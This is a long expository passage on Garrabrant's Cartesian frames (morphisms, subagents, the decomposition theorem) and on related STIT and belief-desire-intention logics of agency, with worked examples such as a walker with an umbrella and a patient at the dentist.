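D's agent can therefore ensure everything that C's agent can. If a keeps the world inside S in every column of C, then g(a) keeps it inside S in every column of D, because g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f) for every f. For this reason, Garrabrant interprets a morphism from C to D as meaning that D's agent is at least as strong as C's.

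"Strong" here can mean having more options or having fewer columns to worry about. He illustrates this with a student deciding whether to study for a test. Yesterday she could also have copied someone else's answers and been certain of an A+, but she decided not to cheat. There is a morphism from today's frame to yesterday's, which has one more option. There is also a morphism from today's frame to the one she would have if she knew that her teacher was demanding, which has no extra option but fewer columns. No morphism connects yesterday's frame with the better-informed one in either direction, so neither version of her counts as stronger than the other.

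Losing columns does not always make an agent better off, since the lost columns may have been good ones. Take a door that opens only if the agent and someone else both turn their keys:

| | other key not turned | other key turned |
|---|---|---|
| leave key | closed | closed |
| turn key | closed | open |

A smaller frame has one row, one column and the world "closed", and there are morphisms between it and the large frame in both directions. Assuming that the other person leaves their key alone turns the large frame into the small one and counts as a gain in strength. Having the agent commit to leaving its own key alone also produces the small frame, but counts as a loss. The frames are not equivalent, because the door can open only in the large one. Equivalence also requires that going from one frame to the other and back return each option to itself or to a duplicate. Here, going from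 the large frame to the small one and back turns "turn key" into "leave key".

Most pairs of large frames have no morphism between them. Garrabrant knows of no efficient general method for checking whether a given pair has one, and conjectures that the problem may be NP-complete, which would make such a method very unlikely.

### Coarser and finer worlds

The two umbrella rows at the start of this section were duplicates only because the worlds did not record which hand the walker used. A function p reduces the level of detail by sending each world in W to a less detailed world in V, with every world in V coming from at least one in W. Applying p to every cell of a frame over W gives a frame over V.

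Garrabrant and his co-authors give the example of an agent who is about to get a snack and can either ask for chocolate or not. The available fruit is either oranges or apples, and there may also be chocolate. The worlds are o (orange), a (apple) and c (chocolate).

| | only oranges | only apples | oranges and chocolate | apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask for chocolate | o | a | c | c |
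| don't ask | o | a | o | a |

This frame has no duplicates. Now suppose that the agent enjoys both fruits at level 2 and chocolate at level 3, and that the modeller wants to keep only the level of enjoyment. Then p(o) = p(a) = 2 and p(c) = 3. The top row becomes 2, 2, 3, 3 and the bottom row 2, 2, 2, 2. The first two columns are now the same, and so are the last two, so the frame shrinks to this:

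| | only fruit | fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| ask for chocolate | 2 | 3 |
| don't ask | 2 | 2 |

The smaller frame leaves out the kind of fruit, which made no difference to the decision.

What an agent can observe also depends on the level of detail in the description. In the example of the walker who can see the weather, the worlds might also record whether she looked at the sky. To observe rain, she would then need an option that matches "take the umbrella without looking" when it rains and "leave it without looking" when the sun shines. She cannot do that without looking, so rain is no longer observable. If p deletes the record of her looking, rain becomes observable again. Garrabrant proves that an observable property stays observable in any coarser description that can still express it. An agent that responds to something usually differs internally from one that doesn't, so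 in a complete physical description an agent would observe almost nothing.

Going from coarse worlds back to detailed ones is harder, because the number 2 could stand for an apple or an orange. In the theory, the environment fills in the missing detail. In the small snack frame, adding the kind of fruit splits each of the two columns, "only fruit" and "fruit and chocolate", into one for oranges and one for apples. This restores the original four-column frame exactly.

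That works because the environment chose the fruit originally. Suppose instead that the agent chooses between an apple and an orange, so its frame has two rows and one column. Coarsening sets both cells to 2 and merges the rows. Refining then gives one row and two columns, so the environment now picks the fruit, and the agent's original choice is not recovered.

### A team and its members

Garrabrant defines subagents by using the same method of filling in detail, with an agent's options in the place of coarse worlds. Suppose that Ann and Ben are going for a walk together and each decides whether to take an umbrella. Neither can see the weather or the other's choice. In the labels below, the first letter stands for Ann's choice, the second for Ben's and the third for the weather. As a team, they have four options:

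| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| both take one | uur | uus |
| only Ann does | unr | uns |
| only Ben does | nur | nus |
| neither does | nnr | nns |

Which of these four options the team carries out depends on both of them. One can write this as another frame, in which Ann is the agent, Ben is the environment and the possible "worlds" are the team's options:

| | Ben takes | Ben leaves |
|---|---|---|
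| Ann takes | both take one | only Ann does |
| Ann leaves | only Ben does | neither does |

Combining the two gives Ann's view of the whole situation. She has two rows, and Ben's choice has joined the weather in her columns:

| | Ben takes, r | Ben takes, s | Ben leaves, r | Ben leaves, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann takes | uur | uus | unr | uns |
| Ann leaves | nur | nus | nnr | nns |

In general, let D = (B, F, ⋆) be a frame over W, and let Z = (A, X, ⋄) be a frame whose possible worlds are the options in B. The combined frame, written D°(Z), has options A and environment states X × F. Option a in state (x, f) leads to the world (a ⋄ x) ⋆ f. A frame C is a subagent of D if it is biextensionally equivalent to D°(Z) for some Z. Strictly, C's agent is the subagent of D's agent. In the example of Ann and Ben, D is the team's frame, Z is the small table of Ann's options against Ben's, and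 C is Ann's frame.

Ann has less control than the team. The team can ensure that its members have exactly one umbrella between them, and it can also prevent this, whereas Ann can do neither. She can ensure that they have at least one by taking hers, but she cannot ensure that they have none.

*Cartesian Frames Definitions* gives an equivalent definition that is often easier to check. C is a subagent of D if, for every column e of C, some morphism (g, h) from C to D and some column f of D satisfy h(f) = e. Ann's frame needs two morphisms to reach all its columns. In one, Ben takes his umbrella, so g maps "Ann takes" to "both take one" and "Ann leaves" to "only Ben does". In the other, Ben leaves his at home.

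### Additive and multiplicative subagents

The driver before she discovers the country road also passes this test, but for her a single morphism reaches every column. The two kinds of subagent in the theory differ in whether one morphism is enough to do this.

C is an additive subagent of D if the two agents face the same environment and C's agent has only some of D's options. Formally, there are sets X, Y and Z, with X contained in Y, and a function from Y × Z to W, such that C is equivalent to the frame with options X and states Z, and D to the frame with options Y and states Z. The smaller set of options usually represents a commitment. For example, if a driver who knows all three roads rules out the country road, the driver with the two remaining options is an additive subagent of the original driver.

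C is a multiplicative subagent of D if C's agent is like one member of a team and D's agent is like the whole team. Formally, there must be sets X, Y and Z and a function from X × Y × Z to W, such that C is equivalent to the frame with options X and states Y × Z, and D is equivalent to the frame with options X × Y and states Z. In Ann's case, X contains her choices, Y contains Ben's and Z contains the possible weather conditions. The two frames differ only in whether Ben's choices are part of the states, as in C, or part of the options, as in D.

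*Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* distinguishes additive subagents, which have fewer options, from multiplicative subagents, which have less refined ones. Each kind has a counterpart that supplies what is missing. A person who has committed to carrying an umbrella is an additive subagent, and her counterpart is the version of her that committed to not carrying one. A football player is a multiplicative subagent whose counterpart is the rest of the team.

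Garrabrant uses the word "subagent" for both relations. He considers them special cases of a single concept, and takes the simplicity of the general definition as evidence for this. The definition departs from the ordinary idea of a part, because two agents that are not equivalent can each be a subagent of the other. In his example, a group has to choose between cake and pie, and its leader can pick cake, pick pie or leave the choice to a deputy. The leader is a member of the group, and so a subagent of it. But if the leader commits to not delegating, the result is an agent who chooses between cake and pie, which is the same frame as that of the whole group. The group is therefore also a subagent of its leader.

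### The decomposition theorem

The two kinds of subagent are enough to build all the others.

**Theorem.** C₀ is a subagent of C₁ if and only if there is a frame C₂ such that C₀ is a multiplicative subagent of C₂ and C₂ is an additive subagent of C₁.

To prove this, suppose first that C₀ is a subagent of C₁. Then there is a frame Z whose possible worlds are C₁'s options, and C₀ is equivalent to C₁°(Z). Some of C₁'s options may not appear anywhere in Z. Let C₂ be C₁ with the rows for those options deleted.

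- C₂ has the same columns as C₁ and some of its rows, so it is an additive subagent of C₁.
- Every option of C₂ appears somewhere in Z, so the agent of Z and its environment together can produce any of them. This makes C₀ a multiplicative subagent of C₂.

For the other direction, additive and multiplicative subagents are both subagents, and a subagent of a subagent is a subagent.

*Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* illustrates the theorem with a group of children who can play either baseball or football against another group. If they choose football, they give up all the options that involve baseball, and the football team is an additive subagent of the original group. Each player is a multiplicative subagent of the football team. A child needs a different frame for each sport, because the child's options and the teammates' possible moves differ between the two games. According to the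 post, the two steps may look less natural in other cases. The theorem guarantees only that some intermediate frame exists, not that anyone ever made the commitment it represents.

### Four operations on frames

Garrabrant and his co-authors define four operations that change what the agent and the environment each contain.

- **Committing** keeps some of the rows and deletes the others.
- **Assuming** keeps some of the columns and deletes the others. The modeller who ruled out the meteor in the previous section was assuming.
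- **Externalising** moves part of the agent's choice into the environment, as with Yosef's first digit.
- **Internalising** divides the environment's states into groups and moves the choice of a group into the agent.

Swapping the rows and columns of a frame turns committing into assuming and externalising into internalising. Committing always yields an additive subagent, and externalising always yields a multiplicative one. Once Yosef has picked his first digit, he is therefore a multiplicative subagent of his pre-game self, just as a player is of a team.

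According to a second decomposition theorem in *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, there is a morphism from C to D exactly when one can turn C into D, up to duplicates, by first making an assumption about the environment and then giving the agent more options. Either step may change nothing. A morphism therefore involves only the two meanings of "stronger" from the example of the student.

If we group the options in the team's frame by what Ben does and externalise his choice, Ann has four options rather than the two in the frame above. Each option must now specify one team option for each thing Ben might do, so Ann can take an umbrella, leave it, copy Ben, or do the opposite. This Ann can see what Ben does before she chooses. Both versions of Ann are multiplicative subagents of the team, and the team's matrix does not determine which one is real.

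Internalising has a similar side effect. Moving Ben's choice into the agent in Ann's two-row frame restores the team's four options, but the new frame has four columns where the team's frame had two. In the extra columns the weather depends on Ben, for example with rain if he takes his umbrella and sun if he doesn't. Garrabrant and his co-authors call internalising the inverse of externalising, but here the modeller gets the original team back only by making an assumption that deletes the two extra columns.

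### Sums, tensors and Chu spaces

Other operations combine two frames into a new one. In the sum of C and D, the agent can choose any option from either frame, and a column specifies one state of C's environment and one of D's. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* describes someone at a chessboard who is thinking about her next move but could also put her plate down on the board and have lunch. The agent who can do either is the sum of the chess player and the diner. In the product, the environment determines which of the two frames applies, and the agent's option specifies what to do in each.

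The umbrella example shows the difference between the product and the sum of two frames. In one frame it is raining and the walker chooses between ur and nr, and in the other it is sunny and she chooses between us and ns. Their product has four rows and two columns, and represents a walker who sees the weather before she chooses. Their sum has four rows and one column, and represents an all-powerful agent who also decides the weather.

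The tensor of two frames puts their agents together as a team. Each of its options is a pair, with one option from each agent. Each of its columns is a pair of functions, one giving the state Ben faces for each of Ann's options, and the other giving the state Ann faces for each of Ben's. The two functions must lead to the same world for every pair of options. When neither Ann nor Ben sees the other's choice, the state each faces must therefore contain the other's actual choice, and the weather must be the same whatever either of them does. Only two columns satisfy these conditions, one for rain and one for sun, so the tensor is exactly the team's frame.

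Mathematicians call frames Chu spaces, and sums, products and tensors were already standard operations on them. They usually study Chu spaces through category theory, which describes objects by the morphisms between them. They also use Chu spaces to give a semantics for linear logic, in which an argument has to use each premise exactly once. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* takes much of its notation from linear logic and presents its results mainly as standard facts. Its contribution is to interpret these facts as statements about agency.

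### What the calculus adds to a game matrix

A game theorist could already write down Ann, Ben and the weather as a table with three players, and regroup the players by hand. The theory of frames provides general definitions for regrouping, commitments and changes in the level of detail. With these definitions, we can compare a team with its members before assigning payoffs to either, and test precisely whether two tables describe the same situation.

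However, it doesn't identify the members of a team. One can split the team's four options so that one "member" decides whether Ann takes an umbrella and the other decides whether Ben does the same as Ann. Both count as multiplicative subagents, although the second is not a person.

Garrabrant and his co-authors hoped that philosophers would apply the theory to existing problems, such as Savage's problem of small worlds. People make decisions using a simplified description of their situation, and Savage asked what guarantees that the best act in that description is also the best in a more detailed one. Coarsening defines exactly how two such descriptions are related, but the paper does not give conditions under which the best act stays the same.

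According to the independence thesis, rational individuals can form irrational groups and irrational individuals can form rational ones. Philosophers have tested the thesis by calling a group rational if all its members do well. With frames, one could instead treat the group as an agent with its own options and judge it by the same standard as a person. This approach would also differ from Arrow's theorem about combining individual preferences into a group preference, which assumes that the individuals and the group rank the same alternatives. Here, their options can differ, as when Ann has two and the team has four. The paper also raises the questions of whether the members' values match the group's and how much harm a member with different values could do. It answers none of these questions, and its main results concern only which agents are subagents of which.

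Most of the applications need numbers that frames do not contain. The paper's conclusion lists probabilities over the environment's states as future work, since the theory cannot express expected utility maximisation without them. Its authors expect utilities to be easier to add, because the snack example already replaces worlds with levels of enjoyment.

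## Logics of choice, belief and intention

Philosophers and computer scientists combined options, beliefs and goals in a single formal language decades before Garrabrant published his theory of frames. They used modal logic, which adds operators such as "the agent believes that" to ordinary logic. *Representing Intentional Notions*, part of a survey of theories of agents, explains why ordinary logic is not enough. The truth of "it is raining and it is cold" depends only on the truth of its two parts, but whether the walker believes that it is raining depends on more than whether it is raining. Modal logic usually handles this by evaluating a sentence in a set of possible worlds. The logics of choice, belief and intention differ mainly in how they pick out that set.

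### Seeing to it that

Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu developed STIT logic, a logic of options, and John Horty extended it to groups. STIT stands for "sees to it that", and the logic describes an action by its result. The thesis *Independent agents in branching time*, for example, paraphrases "Ishmael sails on board the Pequod" as "Ishmael sees to it that Ishmael sails on board the Pequod". This approach is close to Jeffrey's view that an act is a proposition the agent can make true.

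*Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, 2007) sets out the standard model. Time is a tree of moments, where each moment has a single past but may have several futures. A history is a complete path through the tree, so it serves as a possible world. At each moment, an agent's choice partitions the histories passing through that moment into cells. By acting, the agent selects a cell and rules out the histories outside it. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) describes agency in these theories as the ability to restrict the possible histories.

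Suppose the walker decides about her umbrella without seeing the weather. Four histories pass through the moment of choice: ur, us, nr and ns. Her choice has two cells, {ur, us} for taking the umbrella and {nr, ns} for leaving it. These cells are the two rows of the blind umbrella matrix.

The logic evaluates sentences at a moment on a particular history:

- A property is settled if it holds on every history through the moment.
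- The agent sees to it that a property holds if it holds on every history in the cell she actually selects.
- She deliberatively sees to it if, in addition, the property fails on some other history through the moment.

In *Cut-free Calculi and Relational Semantics for Temporal STIT Logics* (2019), a choice "ensures" a property when the property holds throughout the cell. This matches the definition of an ensurable property in a Cartesian frame, with cells in place of rows. An agent can ensure a property S exactly when some cell lies wholly inside S, because otherwise every cell contains a history on which S fails.

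STIT logic also distinguishes what an agent could have ensured from what she did ensure. Staying dry is the property {ur, us, ns}. On history ur, the walker sees to it that she stays dry, because her cell {ur, us} lies inside this property. On history ns she also stays dry, but she doesn't see to it, because she left the umbrella at home and her cell {nr, ns} includes a history in which she gets wet. The deliberative version's extra condition excludes trivial cases. Without it, the walker would see to it that two plus two is four, since this holds on every history in any cell.

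Cells match the rows of a frame's matrix imperfectly, because two rows can contain the same world but two cells never share a history. When the walker can see the weather, the rows for "always take the umbrella" and "take it exactly when it rains" both contain ur. STIT logic avoids this overlap by putting the weather before her choice in the tree. Her cells are {ur} and {nr} after the rain starts, and {us} and {ns} after the sun comes out. A conditional plan is then a combination of cells from different moments. STIT logic takes the order of events as given, whereas Garrabrant had to recover it from the matrix.

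### Several agents at once

If Ann and Ben choose at the same moment, STIT logic requires each of Ann's cells to share at least one history with each of Ben's, a condition called independence of agents. If Ann can ensure that she has an umbrella and Ben can ensure that he has none, there must be a history on which both do so. So if Ann can ensure something, Ben cannot ensure its opposite at the same moment. Horty's group operator treats the overlap of Ann's cell and Ben's cell as a cell of the team, so the team can ensure things that neither can ensure alone.

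Independence implies that one agent can see to it that another sees to something only if that thing is already settled. Suppose Ann sees to it that Ben sees to it that he has an umbrella. Then Ben must be seeing to it on every history in Ann's cell. But Ann's cell overlaps with all of Ben's cells, so he has an umbrella whichever cell he selects, which means this was already settled. Ann can still influence Ben, but only by acting at an earlier moment to change which choices he has later. Balbiani and colleagues use this fact about independence to simplify the logic, defining "it is settled that" as "one agent sees to it that another sees to it that". They also show that deciding whether a formula can be true in some model is NP-complete for one agent but NEXPTIME-complete for two or more, so no polynomial-time method can solve the problem for several agents.

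None of this involves what the agent thinks or wants. A walker who carries an umbrella only because it matches her coat still sees to it that she stays dry, even if she hasn't thought about the weather.

### Beliefs, goals and intentions as sets of worlds

Belief-desire-intention logics add intention as a third attitude alongside belief and desire. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that an intention is a partial plan the agent has committed to carrying out, not just a combination of beliefs and desires. A person may want both to go to the dentist and to stay at home, but once she intends to go, she stops weighing the options and starts working out how to get there.

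In these logics, each attitude links the agent's current situation to a set of worlds. The agent believes something if it is true in every world compatible with her beliefs, and has it as a goal if it is true in every world in her goal set. In *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) model each world as a single timeline. They take belief and goal as basic and define an intention, roughly, as a goal that the agent will keep until she believes that she has achieved it or that it is impossible.

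Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, instead treat intention as a third basic attitude and model each "world" as a tree of possible futures. The branches of a tree represent the agent's options, and the differences between trees represent what she doesn't know. The walker who cannot see the weather has two belief trees, one with rain and one with sun, each with a branch for taking the umbrella and a branch for leaving it. The trees correspond to the columns of the decision matrix and the branches to its rows.

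Rao and Georgeff connect the three attitudes by requiring every belief tree to have a corresponding goal tree, formed by cutting branches off the belief tree. Every goal tree must have a corresponding intention tree, formed in the same way. The agent starts with the futures she believes are open, narrows them to those she wants, and narrows them again to those she commits to.

This requirement prevents her from adopting goals she thinks are impossible. If every goal tree has a branch on which she gets a filling, then every belief tree does too, because each belief tree contains all the branches of at least one goal tree. She therefore believes that a filling is possible. She need not believe that she will get one, because the belief trees may also have branches on which she doesn't.

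### The side-effect problem

A patient intends to have a tooth filled and is certain that it will hurt. It does not seem to follow that she intends to be in pain, but that conclusion is hard to avoid if attitudes are modeled as sets of possible worlds.

Cohen and Levesque require every goal world to be one of the agent's belief worlds, so that her goals are realistic. The patient's goal is to get a filling, so she gets one in every goal world. A filling comes with pain in all her belief worlds, and therefore in all her goal worlds, so pain is also one of her goals. For the same reason, anything she is certain will happen becomes a goal, including tomorrow's sunrise.

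Cohen and Levesque claim that their agents need not intend every side effect they foresee. Suppose a patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that fillings hurt, so that the pain is also one of her goals. If she later stopped believing that fillings hurt, perhaps after hearing about a new anaesthetic, she would drop the pain as a goal and keep the filling. She therefore lacks the lasting commitment to the pain that an intention requires. Rao and Georgeff point out that this works only if she might change her mind. A patient who will always believe that fillings hurt still intends the pain.

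In Rao and Georgeff's own logic, every belief tree must have a matching goal tree, but a goal tree need not match any belief tree. A small example shows what this allows:

| | Branches |
|---|---|
| Belief tree | go to the dentist (filling, pain); stay at home (neither) |
| Goal tree 1 | go to the dentist (filling, pain) |
| Goal tree 2 | go to the dentist (filling, no pain) |

Cutting the second branch off the belief tree gives goal tree 1, so the requirement is met. Suppose the patient's intention trees are the same as her goal trees. She gets a filling in both, so she intends the filling. She is in pain in only one, so she does not intend the pain, however firmly or permanently she believes it will come. She can still use this belief in planning, for example by taking a painkiller with her.

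The solution depends on goal tree 2, which depicts a painless filling that the patient believes is impossible. Without that tree, she would intend the pain. Rao and Georgeff show that an agent can consistently intend the filling without intending the pain, but their rules don't determine which agents have such a tree. A masochist who wanted the pain could have the same beliefs and the same single branch to follow, and the modeller would represent him by leaving out goal tree 2.

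### When to give up an intention

Rao and Georgeff distinguish three ways of keeping an intention. A blindly committed patient who intends to have a tooth filled keeps that intention until she believes the tooth has been filled. A single-minded patient also drops the intention if she comes to believe a filling is impossible, perhaps because every dentist in town has closed. An open-minded patient drops the intention if the filling is no longer one of her goals, for instance because she has decided to have the tooth taken out.

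A blindly committed agent will eventually believe that she has achieved what she intends. By the definition of blind commitment, she either keeps the intention forever or comes to believe that she has succeeded. By another axiom, no agent keeps an intention forever, so she must come to believe that she has succeeded. If her beliefs are also always true, she does succeed.

This theorem is less impressive than it sounds, because its proof uses no assumptions about what the agent does. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that the result holds whether or not the agent acts on her intentions. They also prove a more useful theorem for single-minded agents who perform only intentional actions and don't forget what they believed those actions would lead to. But the first theorem shows that an axiom about attitudes can easily guarantee an outcome in the world without describing any process that would produce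 it.

### Logical omniscience

Treating belief as truth in a set of worlds also makes every agent a perfect reasoner. *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* traces this to two principles, which it states for knowledge:

- If the agent knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, she knows ψ.
- If φ is logically valid, the agent knows φ.

Both principles follow directly from the definition. If φ and "φ implies ψ" are true in every world in the set, then so is ψ, and a valid sentence is true in every world. Together they imply that an agent knows all the logical consequences of what she knows, a problem called logical omniscience. For example, someone who knows the rules of chess would also know whether White can force a win, which no human player has worked out.

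Goals and intentions have the same problem in Rao and Georgeff's logic. The patient intends every logical truth. If she intends to have a filling, she also intends to have a filling or a crown, because there is no possible tree in which she has the first without the second. With goal tree 2, she need not intend side effects that follow from her beliefs about the world, but she must still intend the logical consequences of what she intends. Rao and Georgeff mention a more permissive semantics, due to Brian Chellas, that gives up both principles, but they keep the traditional one.

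Another approach is to store an agent's beliefs as a list of sentences, called a belief base. *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes (extended version)* (De Lima, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) combines this with possible worlds. An agent explicitly believes only the sentences in her base, and implicitly believes whatever is true in all the states that make those sentences true. If the patient's base contains "I will have a filling" and "if I have a filling, it will hurt", she implicitly believes that it will hurt, but she believes it explicitly only if that sentence is also in the base. Omniscience then applies only to implicit belief, where it is harmless because an implicit belief is just something that follows from what she has stored.

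The list also takes less space than a standard possible-worlds model. De Lima and colleagues calculate that such a model would need about 5.5 × 10²³ states for a card game in which four players each hold five cards from a pack of 50.

### Tying the relations to a machine

A more basic objection is that these logics provide no way to determine an agent's sets of worlds. In the dentist example, the patient has goal tree 2 because the modeller put it there. Someone given a working computer program would not know which trees to draw for it. Rao and Georgeff, two of the field's founders, recognised this gap in *BDI Agents* (1995), where they write that formal theories and implementations had developed "in parallel with little or no connection between them".

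In *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency*, Wooldridge (2000) turns the objection into a requirement that theories of agency be computationally grounded, meaning that they can be interpreted in terms of a concrete model of computation. Otherwise, he argues, we cannot claim that their formulas express properties of real systems.

Joseph Halpern and his colleagues had already developed a theory of knowledge that meets this requirement, called interpreted systems. *Observation-based Model for BDI-Agents*, by Su, Sattar and colleagues, starts from this theory. At any time, each agent has a local state, such as the contents of a program's memory, and so does the environment. A global state consists of all these local states. A run is a sequence of global states that represents one way the system could behave over time, and the system is the set of all its possible runs. An agent knows φ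 at a given time in a given run if φ is true at every time, in every run, when the agent has the same local state.

Suppose a thermostat's local state is a single bit, which in every possible run is 1 exactly when the room is below 18 degrees. When the bit is 1, the thermostat knows that the room is below 18 degrees, because this is true at every point where the bit is 1. It doesn't know that the room is at 15 degrees, because the bit is also 1 at 16. If the sensor sometimes sticks, so that in some runs the bit is 1 when the room is at 20 degrees, then the thermostat doesn't know that the room is below 18 degrees, even on days when the sensor works.

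The set of indistinguishable points plays the same role as the belief worlds in the earlier logics, but the modeller does not have to specify it separately, because it follows from the program, the wiring and the ways the environment can behave. A claim about what a machine knows is therefore definitely true or false, and for a finite system a computer can check which. The modeller still has to decide which runs are possible. If the model leaves out the possibility that a sensor sticks, the thermostat will count as knowing more than it does. The thermostat also "knows" every theorem of arithmetic, which is tolerable only if "knowledge" means the information that a state carries, whether or not the machine can use it.

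Knowledge in this sense is always true, because the actual point is always one of those the agent cannot distinguish from it, so the definition does not fit beliefs, which can be false. One way to model beliefs is to leave out some of the possible runs, but someone has to choose which. Another is to assign probabilities to the indistinguishable points and use Bayes's rule to derive degrees of belief from the machine's internal state.

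### Why goals are harder to ground

Su and colleagues extend interpreted systems by giving each agent three sets of runs, one each for belief, desire and intention. The agent believes φ if φ is true at every point in the belief runs where her local state is the same as it is now, and the definitions for desire and intention are similar. Every run in the desire set must also be in the belief set.

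They illustrate this with a cleaning robot. The room is either dirty or clean, and once clean it stays clean. The belief runs are those that start with a dirty room, the desire runs are the belief runs in which the room eventually becomes clean, and the intention runs are those in which it is clean by the next step. Suppose that the robot has a clock, remembers everything it has sensed, and starts in a room that it can see is clean. The robot believes whatever is true in all the belief runs that fit its observations. Since no belief run fits a room that starts clean, it believes everything, including that the room is dirty. Su and colleagues fix this by giving each agent an ordered list of belief sets, which the designer also has to supply, and letting the agent use the first set that fits what it has observed.

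Their model also brings back the side-effect problem. Since all desired runs are belief runs, an agent desires whatever she believes, and a patient who believes that her filling will hurt desires the pain. Intention runs must be possible runs of the system but need not be belief runs, so she can avoid intending the pain if a painless filling is in fact possible. If fillings hurt in every possible run, no run can serve as goal tree 2, and she intends the pain as well.

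The grounding does have practical benefits. Su and colleagues tested a program that checks such claims on two robots cleaning a grid of nine squares. One robot starts with the false belief that a certain clean square is dirty. The checker confirmed in under a second that whenever this robot believes another particular square is dirty, both robots will eventually go there and clean it. It rejected the claim that the robot will go to the clean square and clean it, because the robot may arrive and find nothing to clean. However, the programmer had written each robot as a module with separate parts for beliefs, desires and intentions. The checker could work out what follows from these labels, but it could not test whether they were the right ones.

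Many real programs have the same structure. According to the survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), programming frameworks based on the model use beliefs, desires and intentions as an agent's main data structures, and a filter turns desires that look achievable into intentions. Anyone inspecting such a program can look up its goals in a list that programs written in other ways lack.

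A machine's local states do not fill this gap. They determine what it knows because they vary with the facts, as the thermostat's bit varies with the temperature. But a goal usually concerns something that is not yet a fact. The cleaning robot is supposed to want a clean room while the room is dirty, so this desire cannot consist in a match between its memory and the state of the floor. If we replaced its desire runs with the single run in which the room stays dirty forever, the model's constraints would all be satisfied and the robot would still clean the room at once.

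To separate a machine's goals from side effects and failures, one needs to know what it would have done in other circumstances, such as when a cleaning robot could clean the room without using its battery. If a machine's goals were defined instead as whatever happens in all the runs its program actually produces, the robot's goals would include draining its battery and wearing out its brushes. A robot with a fault that always stopped it before it reached the dirt would not have the goal of cleaning.

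De Lima and colleagues try to derive desires from beliefs. Their language includes two special sentences for each agent, "good" (the agent gets a reward) and "bad" (the agent gets a punishment). The agent desires whatever implies "good" according to her belief base, and is averse to whatever implies "bad" according to it. A state attracts her if it satisfies at least one of her desires. She is realistically attracted to φ if, among the states she considers possible, all those where φ is true attract her.

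This reverses the usual direction of the definition and mostly solves the dentist problem. In the patient's belief base, a filling is good, pain is bad and fillings hurt. She is attracted to the filling because every state with a filling satisfies a desire, and repelled by it because every such state she considers possible includes pain. She is not attracted to pain in general, because she considers it possible to be in pain without getting a filling. But suppose she believes that one particular kind of ache comes only from a new filling. Then every state she considers possible that includes this ache also includes a filling, so by the definition she is realistically attracted to the ache.

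Using one basic notion instead of three makes the theory simpler, and it puts de Lima and colleagues on one side of an old dispute about whether desires reduce to beliefs. It also makes the account depend entirely on the word "good", which the definitions do not connect to what the agent does. If a programmer swapped "good" and "bad" throughout the belief base but left the code that selects actions alone, the patient would still walk to the dentist, yet by the definitions she would have an aversion to fillings and a desire for pain.

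## Adding probabilities and utilities to a set of options

Garrabrant and his co-authors leave probabilities and utilities for later work. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant writes that utility functions "can possibly later be placed on top". A Cartesian frame therefore represents almost nothing about what the agent thinks or wants, unlike the logics of belief and intention.

### Why observables are not beliefs and ensurables are not goals

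Unlike observability, belief comes in degrees and can be wrong. The walker who cannot see the weather may be 60 per cent confident of rain, or even certain of it, on a sunny day.

Ensurable properties are not goals either. The walker can ensure that she has an umbrella and can also ensure that she does not, but she is hardly aiming at both. She would most like to be dry with her hands free, but none of her options guarantees this.

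Beliefs enter a frame only through the choice of columns. Deleting the meteor column means treating a meteor as impossible. The remaining columns list what is possible, but not how likely each possibility is.

Decision theorists make a similar distinction. *Great Expectations. Part I* defines a decision situation as a set of states, a set of consequences and a set of acts, each act being a function from states to consequences. A decision situation does not depend on the decision maker's tastes and beliefs, which a decision problem adds as a utility function and a measure of how plausible each set of states is. A frame is close to a decision situation, with rows as acts and worlds as consequences. The plausibility measure need not be a probability, and *Great Expectations. Part II* generalises expected utility by replacing addition and multiplication with other operations. Ordinary probabilities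 are enough for the examples below.

### Numbers on columns and worlds

Let P give each column of a finite frame a probability, and let u give each possible world a utility. The expected utility of an option a is then

EU(a) = Σ P(e) × u(a · e), summed over all columns e.

For the blind umbrella frame, this gives the same results as the decision matrix. If the walker can see the weather, taking the umbrella exactly when it rains has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.

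The four-column frame for the walker who glances at the sky also needs probabilities to represent the sky as evidence of rain. With the original probabilities on its columns, a dark sky again makes rain more likely. If a dark sky were just as likely in sun as in rain, seeing one would leave the probability of rain at 0.6, and she would gain nothing by looking.

Since the probabilities belong to columns, some properties have a probability only once we fix an option. Staying dry has probability 1 if the walker takes the umbrella and 0.4 if she leaves it, whereas rain has probability 0.6 either way. An agent has a single prior probability for any property it can observe, just as the walker does for rain, because each column lies entirely inside or outside that property.

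Probabilities also make the notion of control less sensitive to unlikely events. Adding the meteor column left the walker with no controllable properties, but if the meteor has a probability of one in a million, she can still choose whether her probability of having an umbrella is 0.999999 or 0.

Utilities seem simpler to add than probabilities. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) uses Cartesian frames to model processes that act on a preference ordering over world states. An ordering is not enough once the columns have probabilities. Adding a second utility function for the environment turns the frame into the normal form of a two-player game. Garrabrant finds it a bit odd to assign utilities to an environment, although it makes sense when the environment is another person.

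A utility function can give two outcomes different values only if they are different worlds in the frame. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* starts from a POMDP, removes the reward and adds the agent's internal states, then sorts agents by whether they value states of the environment, their own internal states or their own acts. To represent someone who values her own happiness as well as the state of her environment, a frame would need worlds that include her internal states. But an agent can observe less as the worlds include more detail about it, so the frame may no longer represent everything she can observe.

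The four tests below check whether these numbers fit the rest of the theory. We derived the tests and their examples from the definitions, and they do not appear in Garrabrant et al.'s paper. The tests take the numbers as given and do not address whether an observer could recover them from the agent's choices.

### Carrying probabilities along a morphism

Take a morphism (g, h) from C to D, so that a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f, and suppose D's agent has a probability Q over D's columns. We can carry it back to C by giving each column of C the total probability of the columns that h sends to it. For every option a of C,

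EU_C(a) = Σ Q(f) × u(a · h(f)) = Σ Q(f) × u(g(a) ⋆ f) = EU_D(g(a)),

where both sums run over the columns f of D. The middle step is the morphism equation.

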